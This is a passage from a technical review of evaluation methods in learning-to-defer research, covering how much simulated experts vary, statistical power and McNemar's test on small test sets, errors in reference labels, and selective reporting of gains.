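Simulating an expert by drawing from pooled labels can hide how much individual annotators differ. On CIFAR-10H, the simulated annotator of Mozannar and Sontag was right on 91.0% of cats, 97.8% of horses and 95.22% of all images. Its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points over 100 runs. The accuracy of the 2,571 human annotators varied far more, with a mean of 94.87% and a standard deviation of 5.28 points, according to Bary and colleagues.

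Part of that spread is luck, because each person labelled only 200 images. For someone who is right 94.87% of the time, the luck of 200 images has a standard deviation of about 1.56 points. Removing it leaves

$$\sqrt{5.28^2-1.56^2}\approx 5.0$$

points of difference between people. The 0.18 points come from the same kind of luck, spread over thousands of images. In terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation, redrawing labels reproduces only about a thousandth of the variation between people.

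The 1.2-point gain over separate training in the 2020 experiment depends on which annotator answers. The team-trained system deferred about 48% of the images and the separately trained baseline about 21%, so the team-trained system relied more on the annotator. If the annotator is five points less accurate than average on the images each system defers, and neither system is retrained, the team-trained system loses about 2.4 points and the baseline about 1.0. The 1.2-point gain becomes a loss of about 0.2 points. With an annotator who is five points more accurate than average, the gain rises to about 2.6 points.

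On these assumptions, the gain has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across annotators, which is larger than the average gain. The pooled labels still give a fair estimate of that average, since better and worse annotators cancel out, but they are not enough to estimate how many people team training would help. Retraining the system for each person would probably narrow the range, because it could learn to defer less often to a weak annotator.

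People probably differ more on harder tasks. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that the creators of CIFAR-10H gave participants unlimited time and removed anyone who scored below 75% on easy images. *CROWDLAB* (2022) calls agreement between the annotators unrealistically high for a benchmark of this kind, because the images are easy to label.

Only some experiments on CIFAR-10H vary the human annotators. Montreuil and colleagues drew new annotators for each of their five runs, but in pools of five to twenty, which should vary less than individuals do. Dang and colleagues divided the annotations into three groups and treated each group as one expert. They then made each expert unreliable outside four chosen classes, which cut accuracy to between 43% and 45%. An expert who is right 95% of the time on four classes and guesses on the other six would score 44%, so the differences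 between these experts come almost entirely from the programmed rule, and the human labels contribute only a few errors on each expert's four chosen classes.

An individual expert's performance can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

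The nine annotators' results are weak evidence of real decline. Each half contains about 100 images, and someone with a constant accuracy of 90% would show a fall that large about once in 150 sessions. Among 2,571 people, a handful of such falls could occur by chance. The mammography figures are a better reason to expect drift. Mou and colleagues address drift with a deferral rule that depends on whether the expert's recent answers were right. In their simulations, the rule was consistently more accurate than a standard system that ignores time.

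### Fifty simulated fraud analysts

FiFAR is the most detailed attempt to test deferral with many different experts. It contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts who review bank account applications. The applications come from a public dataset of a million cases generated from anonymised records of real fraud. Alves and colleagues use the same general kind of analyst in their DeCCaF experiment.

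For an application with features *x*, an analyst's probabilities of error are

$$P(\text{false alarm})=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha s),\qquad P(\text{missed fraud})=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha s)$$

$$s=\frac{w\cdot x+w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w\cdot w+w_M^2}}$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> set the analyst's basic error rates. The weights *w* determine which features influence the analyst, and *w<sub>M</sub>* determines the influence of *M*(*x*), a rescaled version of the fraud model's score. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of the weights' overall size, so α alone controls how strongly errors depend on the case. If α is zero, the formula reduces to constant label noise. With β<sub>0</sub> = −3 and α = 1, the chance of a false alarm is 11.9% when *s* is −1, 4.7% when *s* is 0, and 1.8% when *s* is 1. Because the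 signs are opposite, whatever makes an analyst more suspicious produces more false alarms and fewer missed frauds.

The analysts belong to four groups with similar overall error rates. Standard analysts use about twelve features on average, along with the model's score. Model-agreeing analysts follow the score closely, sparse analysts use fewer features, and unfair analysts are more likely to reject legitimate applications from older customers. The simulation also limits how many cases each analyst can handle and makes some analysts unavailable in certain scenarios.

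Alves and colleagues compared three ways of assigning cases. All three automatically reject the applications with the highest fraud scores, send the next highest to the analysts and accept the rest. The simplest assigns cases to analysts at random. The other two train a model to predict each analyst's errors, using data in which only one analyst has judged each case. The greedy method takes the cases one at a time and gives each to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost. The batch method assigns a whole batch so that its total predicted cost is as low as possible.

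The table gives the weighted total of errors on the test set, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05. Each figure averages the published results over the same four combinations of batch size and share of cases deferred. Leaving every decision to the fraud model gives a total of 918.

| Available analysts | Random assignment | Greedy | Batch | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
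| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 | Random, greedy, batch |
| Model-agreeing | 815 | 888 | 796 | Batch, random, greedy |
| Sparse | 759 | 758 | 742 | Batch, then a tie |
| Unfair | 724 | 717 | 699 | Batch, greedy, random |
| All four groups | 754 | 781 | 776 | Random, batch, greedy |

With standard analysts, random assignment ranks first and the batch method ranks last. The batch method ranks first with each of the other three groups, and random assignment ranks last with unfair analysts. In individual scenarios, random assignment beats the batch method by 34 to 46 units with standard analysts and trails it by 3 to 35 units with the other groups. Standard deviations within scenarios range from 1 to 13 units, so the smallest of these differences could be noise, but the overall reversal is too large to be noise.

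A possible reason is that some analysts are easier to predict. Sparse analysts depend on few features, and one feature dominates the decisions of the model-agreeing and unfair groups. Standard analysts combine more influences, and the training data contain few frauds for learning how often each analyst misses one. If this explanation is right, simple simulated experts favour methods that model the expert. A researcher would conclude that predicting analysts' errors helps after testing only sparse analysts, but that it does harm after testing only standard ones. Most CIFAR-10 experiments use experts that are simpler than any of these analysts.

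A later paper in *Scientific Data*, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* (2025), presents the generator as a general tool called OpenL2D. Its version of FiFAR contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on 30,000 cases. The paper reports that these analysts resemble real experts in how consistent they are and how often they agree with one another. It also reports that the ranking of learning-to-defer algorithms again changes significantly depending on which experts are available.

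These analysts are still simulated, and two groups of experts can have the same rates of consistency and agreement while making mistakes on quite different cases. The formula also assumes that each feature pushes an analyst's errors in only one direction, whereas a real analyst might distrust both very low and very high incomes. The 2023 comparison doesn't test team training, because all three methods use the same separately trained fraud model. The researchers included no established learning-to-defer method because they found none that could respect each analyst's workload limit. The reversal shows that rankings of assignment methods can depend on the experts, but no one has measured how often the choice of experts changes whether team training or separate training performs better.

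### Experts missing from the training data

Training with some experts and testing with others checks more directly whether a result extends to new experts. Most systems are not built for this because they learn the habits of particular experts. Tailor and colleagues designed a system that can adapt to a new expert. Before it starts deferring to that person, it receives a small sample of their past answers with the correct labels, such as answers on 50 images for CIFAR-10. One version uses the sample to fine-tune the deferral rule. Another passes it through a network that summarizes the expert's abilities, and the deferral rule uses that summary. The baseline is a system trained for the average expert.

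A small artificial example shows how averaging across experts leads to poor deferrals. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, or 59% on average, and the classifier could only guess in one difficult region of the data. The baseline made the same deferrals whichever expert was available, so it deferred too often to the worst and too rarely to the best. The adaptive system never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best one every case in the difficult region.

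For CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions, the researchers trained with ten simulated experts, then replaced five with new ones for testing. Each expert always identified one class correctly (five for traffic signs). On the other classes, it was right with probability *p* and otherwise guessed. When *p* was low, the experts had distinct specialities and the adaptive system was clearly more accurate than the baseline, but its lead narrowed as *p* rose.

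Tailor and colleagues attribute the narrowing to experts becoming more alike, as theory predicts. But raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.95 also makes the experts much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, their average rises from under 30% to about 96%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of skill. A cleaner experiment would hold average accuracy constant and change only how much the experts' specialities overlap.

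Ramgolam and colleagues also tested on five familiar and five new experts. Their method needs fewer expert labels because it predicts the missing ones from a small sample of each expert's answers. The table shows system accuracy with about 100 labels per expert. The adaptive system is the version without an attention mechanism, a component that gives more weight to past cases resembling the current one.

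| Data | Classifier alone | Trained for the average expert | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.8 | 90.2 | 92.9 |

Adapting to the individual expert added between 1.4 and 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, most of the gain over the classifier came without adaptation, largely because the experts were strong and the classifier was deliberately small.

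It is harder to tell how well the adaptive system handled the new experts, because the paper's accuracy figures combine them with the familiar ones. The paper states that the results hold for both groups, but the 3.3-point lead on CIFAR-10 could be the same for both or, in principle, 6.6 points with the familiar experts and zero with the new ones. The new experts were also similar to the familiar ones. Each knew eight of the ten classes, so any two experts had at least six in common. A radiologist from another hospital, with different training and equipment, might be a much harder test. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to describe experts, argues that earlier methods for unseen experts have significant limitations.

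### Treating experts and cases as random

Radiology has a standard method for this problem. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists, called readers, each interpret the same set of images with both techniques being compared. The analysis treats the readers and images as random samples so that the conclusion applies to other radiologists and patients. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published an influential version of this analysis in 1992.

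The same model fits learning to defer if experts take the place of readers. Let *Y<sub>ijk</sub>* be 1 if the system trained with method *i* and working with expert *j* gets case *k* right, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+R_j+C_k+(\tau R)_{ij}+(\tau C)_{ik}+(RC)_{jk}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the overall average, τ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of the method, *R<sub>j</sub>* is the effect of the expert and *C<sub>k</sub>* is the effect of the case. The terms in brackets are interactions between these effects. For example, (τ*R*)<sub>ij</sub> is positive if method *i* works better with expert *j* than their separate effects would suggest. The last term, ε<sub>ijk</sub>, is whatever remains. The method effects are fixed, and all effects involving an expert or a case are random.

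Subtracting one method's results from the other's, as in any paired comparison, removes μ, *R<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>k</sub>* and (*RC*)<sub>jk</sub>, because they are the same for both. What remains is the gain and its variation. If *J* experts all answer the same *K* cases, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{JK}$$

where σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of the gain from expert to expert, σ<sub>C</sub> is the standard deviation from case to case, and σ<sub>ε</sub> covers the remaining variation.

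More test cases shrink the second and third terms, but neither they nor more training seeds change σ<sub>R</sub>²/*J*. If σ<sub>R</sub> is about 1.4 points, the rough estimate from the CIFAR-10H annotators, differences between experts alone give the average gain a standard error of 1.4 points with one annotator, 0.44 with ten and 0.26 with thirty. Researchers need at least two experts to estimate σ<sub>R</sub>, and a hundred sets of answers drawn for the same average annotator count as only one.

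## What small test sets can and cannot show

The variance of an average gain includes a term, σ<sub>C</sub>²/*K*, that shrinks only when researchers add test cases. Test cases are expensive in learning to defer because each one needs an expert's answer as well as a correct label. Some commonly used datasets leave only about 200 cases for testing, so a gain of one percentage point is a difference of two cases.

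### The error of an accuracy and of a difference

Suppose that the trained system and the expert are fixed, and that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Each case scores 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is *p*, one score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

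The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a system that is right 90% of the time, 800 test cases give a standard error of 1.06 percentage points and a margin of 2.1 points.

A gain is a difference between two systems, usually on the same cases. Give each case a score *D* of +1 if only the team-trained system is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of *D* is the gain, Δ. Since *D*² is 1 on exactly the cases where the two systems differ, its average is the discordant fraction, *d*. The variance of *D* is the average of *D*² minus the square of the average of *D*, or *d* − Δ², and the standard error of the gain is

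$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) use this formula in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* to plan tests of compressed language models, but it applies to any two systems that answer the same cases. For small gains, Δ² is tiny, so the error depends almost entirely on *d* and *n*.

Papers seldom report *d*, but their accuracies put limits on it. It is at least the gain in accuracy and at most the sum of the two error rates. If two systems are each right 90% of the time, *d* is at most 0.20. With separate samples, the formula uses 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 in place of *d*, so a paired test needs fewer cases whenever *d* is below 0.18. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test.

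### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for two classifiers on the same cases is McNemar's, and it uses only the discordant ones. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the team-trained system gets right, and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. If the systems were equally good, each discordant case would be like a coin toss. The test therefore asks how surprising the split between *b* and *c* would be for a fair coin. With many discordant cases, researchers can compare

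$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with 3.84, the value it would exceed 5% of the time by chance.

With 240 test cases and *d* = 0.10, 24 cases are discordant. If they split 15 to 9 in favor of the team-trained system, it gains 2.5 points, but the statistic is only 1.5 and the *p*-value is about 0.22. A split of 17 to 7, a gain of 4.2 points, is borderline because the formula gives *p* = 0.04 while the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.06. The mid-*p* version, a compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split and also gives 0.04.

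The exact test cannot give a result significant at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant cases. When all the discordant cases favour one system, five give *p* = 0.0625 and six give *p* = 0.031. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this limit to a benchmark of 60 tasks, where six tasks are ten percentage points. In CAMELYON16, which has 127 slides, six slides are 4.7 points. Some of the comparisons by Wilder and colleagues on those slides did not reach significance.

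### Test sizes in a widely used benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues randomly split each dataset in their 2023 benchmark into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows the test sizes this implies for their five real datasets. ImageNet-16H contains photographs with added noise, and COMPASS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending. The accuracies are rough values from the published plots. The last two columns assume *d* = 0.10, and the final column gives the true gain that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

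| Dataset | Test cases | Assumed accuracy (%) | 95% margin, one accuracy (points) | 95% margin, paired difference (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 200 | 70 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-16H | 240 | 80 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 800 | 90 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 95 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | 92 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

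The paired margin on ImageNet-16H is 4 points, so a measured one-point gain could easily be a true gain of three points or a true loss of two. The CIFAR-10H margin is a little too wide, because the best systems are right about 96% of the time and two such systems can differ on at most 8% of cases. At *d* = 0.08, the margin is 1.2 points.

In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiment with simulated experts, the new loss beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average and 2.8 at most. A fifth of that dataset is 12,000 images, enough to detect a gain of about 0.8 points at *d* = 0.10. Simulated experts make such large test sets possible because a program can label any number of images.

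Error bars often leave out the error that comes from the choice of test images. Montreuil and colleagues report gains of 0.1 to 0.5 points on 2,000 CIFAR-10H test images, but their error bars cover only the draw of annotators. Even if the two systems differed on only 2% of the images, the margin from the choice of images would be 0.6 points. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* uses 2,005 test images for skin lesions, 7,180 for colon tissue and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. Its error bars come from retraining the deferral rule with 11 seeds while the two underlying models stay fixed. If those error bars were zero, the margin on the skin-lesion images would still be about a point when the systems differed on 5% of them (*d* = 0.05).

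### How many cases a one-point gain needs

A result is significant if the measured gain is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, half of all experiments would fall short by bad luck. For an 80% chance of success, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

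$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

For a one-point gain with *d* = 0.10, this is 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 7,800 cases. At *d* = 0.05, it is about 3,900. The table also includes two other gains and the best possible scenario, in which every discordant case favours the better system, so *d* equals the gain.

| True gain (points) | Cases needed, *d* = 0.10 | Cases needed, *d* = 0.05 | Cases needed, *d* equal to the gain |
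|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31,400 | 15,700 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 7,800 | 3,900 | 800 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 970 | 400 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of test cases needed at a fixed *d*. If a fifth of the data goes to testing, 7,800 test cases require a dataset of about 39,000 cases with expert answers. The largest real dataset in the 2023 benchmark has 25,000, and the NIH chest X-ray collection has 4,374 images. Even if a system needed no training data and could be tested on all 4,374 images, the test would have 80% power at *d* = 0.10 only if the true gain were at least 1.3 points.

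Most of the reported gains over separate training are near or below one point. The median gain in the 2020 experiments with simulated experts was 0.9 points, and the hate-speech gain was 0.49. The hate-speech test sets had about 7,400 tweets, which gives a paired margin of 0.5 points at *d* = 0.05 and 0.7 at *d* = 0.10. The 0.49-point gain is therefore just inside the smaller margin, even without counting variation from seeds or experts.

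Natural language processing research had the same problem earlier. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest improvement that each test set in a popular benchmark could reliably detect, and compared it with the improvements claimed in papers. On a task with 1,725 test cases, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.62 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63. On another with 1,821 cases, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. The benchmark's larger test sets, with 3,000 cases or more, could reliably detect the gains typical at the time.

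Card and colleagues also point out that low power makes significant results misleading. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points, with 2,000 test cases and *d* = 0.05. The standard error is also 0.5 points, so a measured gain must be at least 0.98 points to be significant. Only about one experiment in six would reach that threshold, and the significant gains would average about 1.25 points, two and a half times the true gain.

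*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) shows how small test sets affect real results. Lin tested methods for choosing which frames of a long video to show a model before it answers a question. In 20,000 random draws of 200 questions from the full set of 900, the effect went in the opposite direction from the full-set effect 35.8% of the time. One gain, from frame selection combined with a transcript, was 6.5 points on the 200 questions used during development and 1.7 on all 900. With 200 questions, the smallest detectable effect was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in that field typically report gains of 1 to 5. These detectable effects imply that *d* was roughly 0.18 to 0.28, so the methods disagreed much more often than the table for deferral assumes.

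Even ten thousand cases can be too few to establish whether a half-point difference is real. In Kotawala's example, two language models score 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. McNemar's formula gives *p* = 0.049, while the exact test gives 0.054. The benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

### Why two deferral systems often agree

Deferral has one statistical advantage over ordinary model comparisons. When both systems send a case to the same expert, they get the same answer, so the case can't be discordant. Only cases that at least one system keeps can contribute to *d*. If both systems defer the same 40% of cases and differ on 8% of the rest, *d* is 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.048. With *d* near that value, detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,900 cases.

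The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H shows how much this can help. The systems' error rates were 3.71% and 4.91%, so *d* was at most 0.086. The baseline deferred about 21% of the images, and the annotator was wrong on about 9% of those, which accounts for 1.8 points of its error. If the team-trained system deferred all the same images, and the annotator gave the same answers, then both systems made these errors and *d* was at most

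$$0.0371+0.0491-2\times 0.018\approx 0.05$$

With 5,000 test images, the paired margin is 0.6 points with the assumption about shared deferrals and 0.8 without it. The reported gain of 1.2 points exceeds both. By this measure, it is one of the better-supported results in the literature, although the margin covers only the choice of test images and doesn't account for variation between annotators.

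The advantage disappears if the program draws a fresh answer from the simulated expert for each system. An expert who is right 95% of the time would then be right for one system and wrong for the other on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the cases that both systems defer. Recording one answer per case and using it for both removes this noise.

The advantage is also smaller when the two systems defer at very different rates, as they often did in the 2020 experiments. On many cases, one system then uses the expert's answer while the other uses a classifier's, and the errors of the expert and the classifier may overlap little. Researchers can estimate *d* before they use the test set. Card and colleagues found that, on one question-answering benchmark, agreement between pairs of models on the validation data correlated at 0.99 with their agreement on the test data.

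### Intervals for a few hundred cases or fewer

The margins above assume that averages follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few cases or almost no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, generated thousands of artificial test sets with known accuracies. With 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases it did so even less often.

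The Wilson interval is a better choice for a single accuracy, which it pulls towards 50%, and it can't extend past 100%. For a system that is right on 95 of 100 cases, the usual interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%, and the Wilson interval from 88.8% to 97.8%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For paired comparisons, they prefer a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems.

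Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees about the Wilson interval but not about the paired one. In Arawjo's simulations of test sets with 15 to 100 cases, an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case reliability than the Bayesian method and was much faster. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary case in favour of each system before applying the usual formula. If two systems have identical results on 100 cases, the usual interval for the gain has zero width, as if the test had proved them equal, while the Bonett–Price interval is ±2.7 points.

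Arawjo also recommends the mid-*p* version of McNemar's test, and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases. The bootstrap resamples the test cases many times and measures how much the result changes. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap methods in the simulations reached 95% coverage, even with 100 cases. The Bonett–Price method did better in a direct comparison and needs only four counts, so it is more practical for a small deferral experiment. Gao and colleagues' capacity test, with about 105 images, is the sort of experiment that needs it, though a better interval only describes the uncertainty more accurately and does not reduce it.

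### Repeated splits of the same cases

Many papers try to get more from a small dataset by splitting it at random several times. Mozannar and colleagues used five splits. On ImageNet-16H, five test sets of 240 images give 1,200 results, but the test sets overlap. Each image has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of missing all five, so the results come from only about 800 different images.

Cross-validation avoids the repeats by dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn. This gives a single result for every image, and at *d* = 0.10 the margin falls from 4.0 points to about 1.8. Further reshuffling adds no new images. Zhuang and colleagues point out that power on language benchmarks likewise depends on the total number of cases, however researchers divide them. Five splits of 100 questions can detect a difference of about 4.0 points at *d* = 0.10, the same as one test of 500.

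More splits average out the luck of training, but not the luck of which cases are in the dataset. The correction for overlapping splits allows for the latter. The spread between splits can also mislead. With 100 cases and 45% accuracy, random sampling alone makes results vary by about 5 points from split to split. Comparing that figure with a gain averaged over all the splits is misleading because the average draws on 500 cases.

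### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations assume that the reference label, which decides who was right, is correct. In medicine, that label is often another person's opinion. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sets of labels for the same 650 chest X-rays. Two annotators working from the images recorded fluid around the lungs in 122 and 114 of them. In labels based on the written radiology reports, the counts were 92 and 93. The image labels and the report labels therefore differ on at least 3% of the X-rays, which is more than most of the gains in question.

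In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts reviewed 120 images from each of two large public collections, including CheXpert, which Mozannar and Sontag used for their simulated radiologists. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels overall. The sample had equal numbers of images from six categories, so the agreement rate for typical patients could be different, and the margin of error on 120 images is about 9 percentage points. Even so, such low agreement is hard to reconcile with the labels being close to the truth.

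If the labels are wrong at random, they shrink the measured gain. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share *e* of the reference labels are wrong, regardless of what the systems do. On a discordant case, a wrong reference label gives the credit to the wrong system. The measured gain is therefore

$$(1-e)\Delta-e\Delta=(1-2e)\Delta$$

while *d* stays the same. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true gain of 1 point appears as 0.8, and the number of cases needed at *d* = 0.10 rises from 7,800 to about 12,300.

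Errors that the expert and the reference share are more serious, because they can create a false gain. Mozannar and colleagues describe the reference for two datasets in their benchmark, hate speech and the chest X-rays, as a consensus of several annotators. They describe the expert's answer as a random choice from the same annotations, so it is one of the annotations used to produce the reference.

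Suppose three annotators each give every case one of two labels, each is independently right 80% of the time, and the majority label becomes the reference. All three agree on 52% of cases. If a randomly chosen annotator serves as the expert, the expert matches the reference on all of those cases and on two-thirds of the other 48%, for a measured accuracy of 84%. A fourth, equally accurate annotator without a vote would match the reference only 73.8% of the time, as would a classifier that is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors.

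If a system moves 20% of cases from this classifier to the expert, its true accuracy stays the same, since both are right 80% of the time. But its measured accuracy rises by 0.2 × (84 − 73.8), or about 2 points. Team-trained systems often defer more than their baselines, so this bias could easily favour them. Adding test cases would make the false gain look more certain without reducing it.

The bias shrinks as the number of annotators grows. With about fifty labels per image, as on CIFAR-10H, one person's vote would hardly matter. The benchmark avoids the problem altogether on CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and COMPASS because the expert's answers come from a separate source. The chest X-ray collection could avoid it too, since, according to Alves and colleagues, a team of three radiologists independent of its 22 experts set the reference labels.

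## Selective reporting and unequal comparisons

A researcher's choices about what to compare and which results to report can make a gain look larger than it is, as can errors in the reference labels. Most of the choices in this section are common practice, the papers usually disclose them, and none amounts to misconduct. They matter because any of them can produce a gain as small as one point.

### How much selection can add

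Suppose a researcher tries *n* versions of a method that are all equally good. Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the researcher reports the highest. On average, it exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the share of it that lies below *z*. For three versions this comes to 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ. For ten it is about 1.54σ.

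| Noise σ (points) | Best of 3 adds (points) | Best of 10 adds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.54 |

At σ = 0.5, a reported one-point gain shrinks to about 0.6 points if the researcher picked the best of three versions, and to about 0.2 if there were ten. At σ = 0.65, the best of ten would show a one-point gain even if the method were no better than the baseline. Averaging five independent runs reduces σ from 0.5 to 0.22, so picking the best of ten adds only 0.34 points.

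These figures are upper estimates for most experiments, because versions tested on the same cases tend to have correlated results. If the correlation is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Selection also adds very little inflation when one version is truly far better than the others. If the baseline gets as many tries as the new method and is equally noisy, the two inflations cancel on average, but comparing the best of ten with the best of three still leaves a bias of 0.69σ. Choosing a version on validation data and then measuring it on separate test data removes the problem, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second.

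### Reporting the best setting

The 6.39-point gain that Mozannar and Sontag found on synthetic data is for the best of three values of α. They mention only training and test data for that experiment, so they may have chosen α on the test data. Even so, the selection must have added almost nothing to the gain, because the other two values only matched separate training and were far behind the best one. If all three had been equally good, the selection could have added up to 1.2 points, given the gain's standard error of about 1.4 points.

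In the same table, the team-trained system beat the mixture-of-experts loss by 2.01 points, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 4.06. This result is less robust, because if the gain were inflated by 0.2 points, correcting it would bring zero inside the interval.

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, only the joint models benefited from selection. Wilder and colleagues trained them with a range of weights on the query cost and, at each query cost, plotted the version with the lowest total cost. They don't describe doing this for the fixed models. They also describe no validation set for either dataset, so they seem to have selected the versions using the same data as the reported results.

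The procedure is arguably reasonable, because the best training weight for a given price isn't known in advance and anyone using the joint system would have to try several. The fixed value-of-information system doesn't need this, because its decision rule includes the price and adapts without retraining. But the fixed system therefore has only one chance at a lucky result, while the joint system has several.

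If two versions of the joint model disagree on 5% of the 127 slides in CAMELYON16, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of 2.0 points, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points for each version. Selecting the best of three would then make it look roughly 1.2 points better than it is. The two-layer models on CAMELYON16 reduced cost by an average of 2% or less. Even if the cost were 0.5 per slide, the same as tossing a coin, a 2% reduction would be only one point, so selection could account for all of it.

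Galaxy Zoo has 4,000 test images, which lowers σ to 0.25 points, so picking the best of ten versions gains about 0.4 points by chance. That could explain the 39% average reduction for one-layer models only if the fixed system's cost were about one error per hundred images, which seems far too low for such a simple model. I would trust that result and discount the small reductions on CAMELYON16.

### Experts that suit the method

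A simulated expert with a sharp boundary of competence gives the deferral rule an easy pattern to learn. Researchers choose the boundary, so they can choose one that suits their method. Mozannar and Sontag modelled the data in their synthetic experiment on their own illustration of how separate training fails. The experiment, which they call a toy example, is good evidence that team training can help a great deal in the right circumstances, but it does not show how often those circumstances occur.

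In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues similarly generated data with a perfect linear solution, the case their new loss was designed for. They also tested the loss on data without a perfect solution and on five real datasets, where it was only competitive.

Montreuil and colleagues went further and designed each of their synthetic tests around the predicted weakness of a particular competing method. In one test, 24 experts largely duplicate one another. The new system's error was 0.02 percentage points above the best possible, compared with 23.8 for PiCCE and 34.8 for the cross-entropy loss. Another test includes a rare specialist, whom the new system chose 99.4% of the time and PiCCE never chose. Such tests are a sensible way to check an explanation of why a loss fails, but with human annotators on CIFAR-10H, the new system beat the best older loss by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

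Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, tested one method with both simulated and human experts. The method can let the model answer, defer to a chosen expert, or combine the two answers. They measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, the simulated experts were always right on six or seven of twenty groups of classes and wrong half the time on the rest. The method beat the next best by 7.7 points in that test, and by 1.0 to 2.8 points in four comparisons that used human experts.

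A sharp boundary between simulated experts' domains makes a large gain like that one possible but doesn't guarantee it. The same paper has two other datasets with simulated specialists, and there the lead was only 0.9 and 1.3 points. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) tests a new loss on CIFAR-10 with two experts who each have "a clear domain of expertise", and describes the result as only comparable to the one-vs-all loss.

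### Systems that use the expert more

In the CIFAR-10H experiment of 2020, the team-trained system answered 52% of the images itself and the separate-training baseline answered 79%. The 1.2-point gain therefore compares two systems that made very different demands on the annotator. Dividing the gain by the extra deferrals gives the query price at which it disappears:

$$k=\frac{96.29-95.09}{79.48-51.67}\approx 0.043$$

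If a query costs more than 0.043 errors, or one error for every 23 queries, the baseline is the cheaper system.

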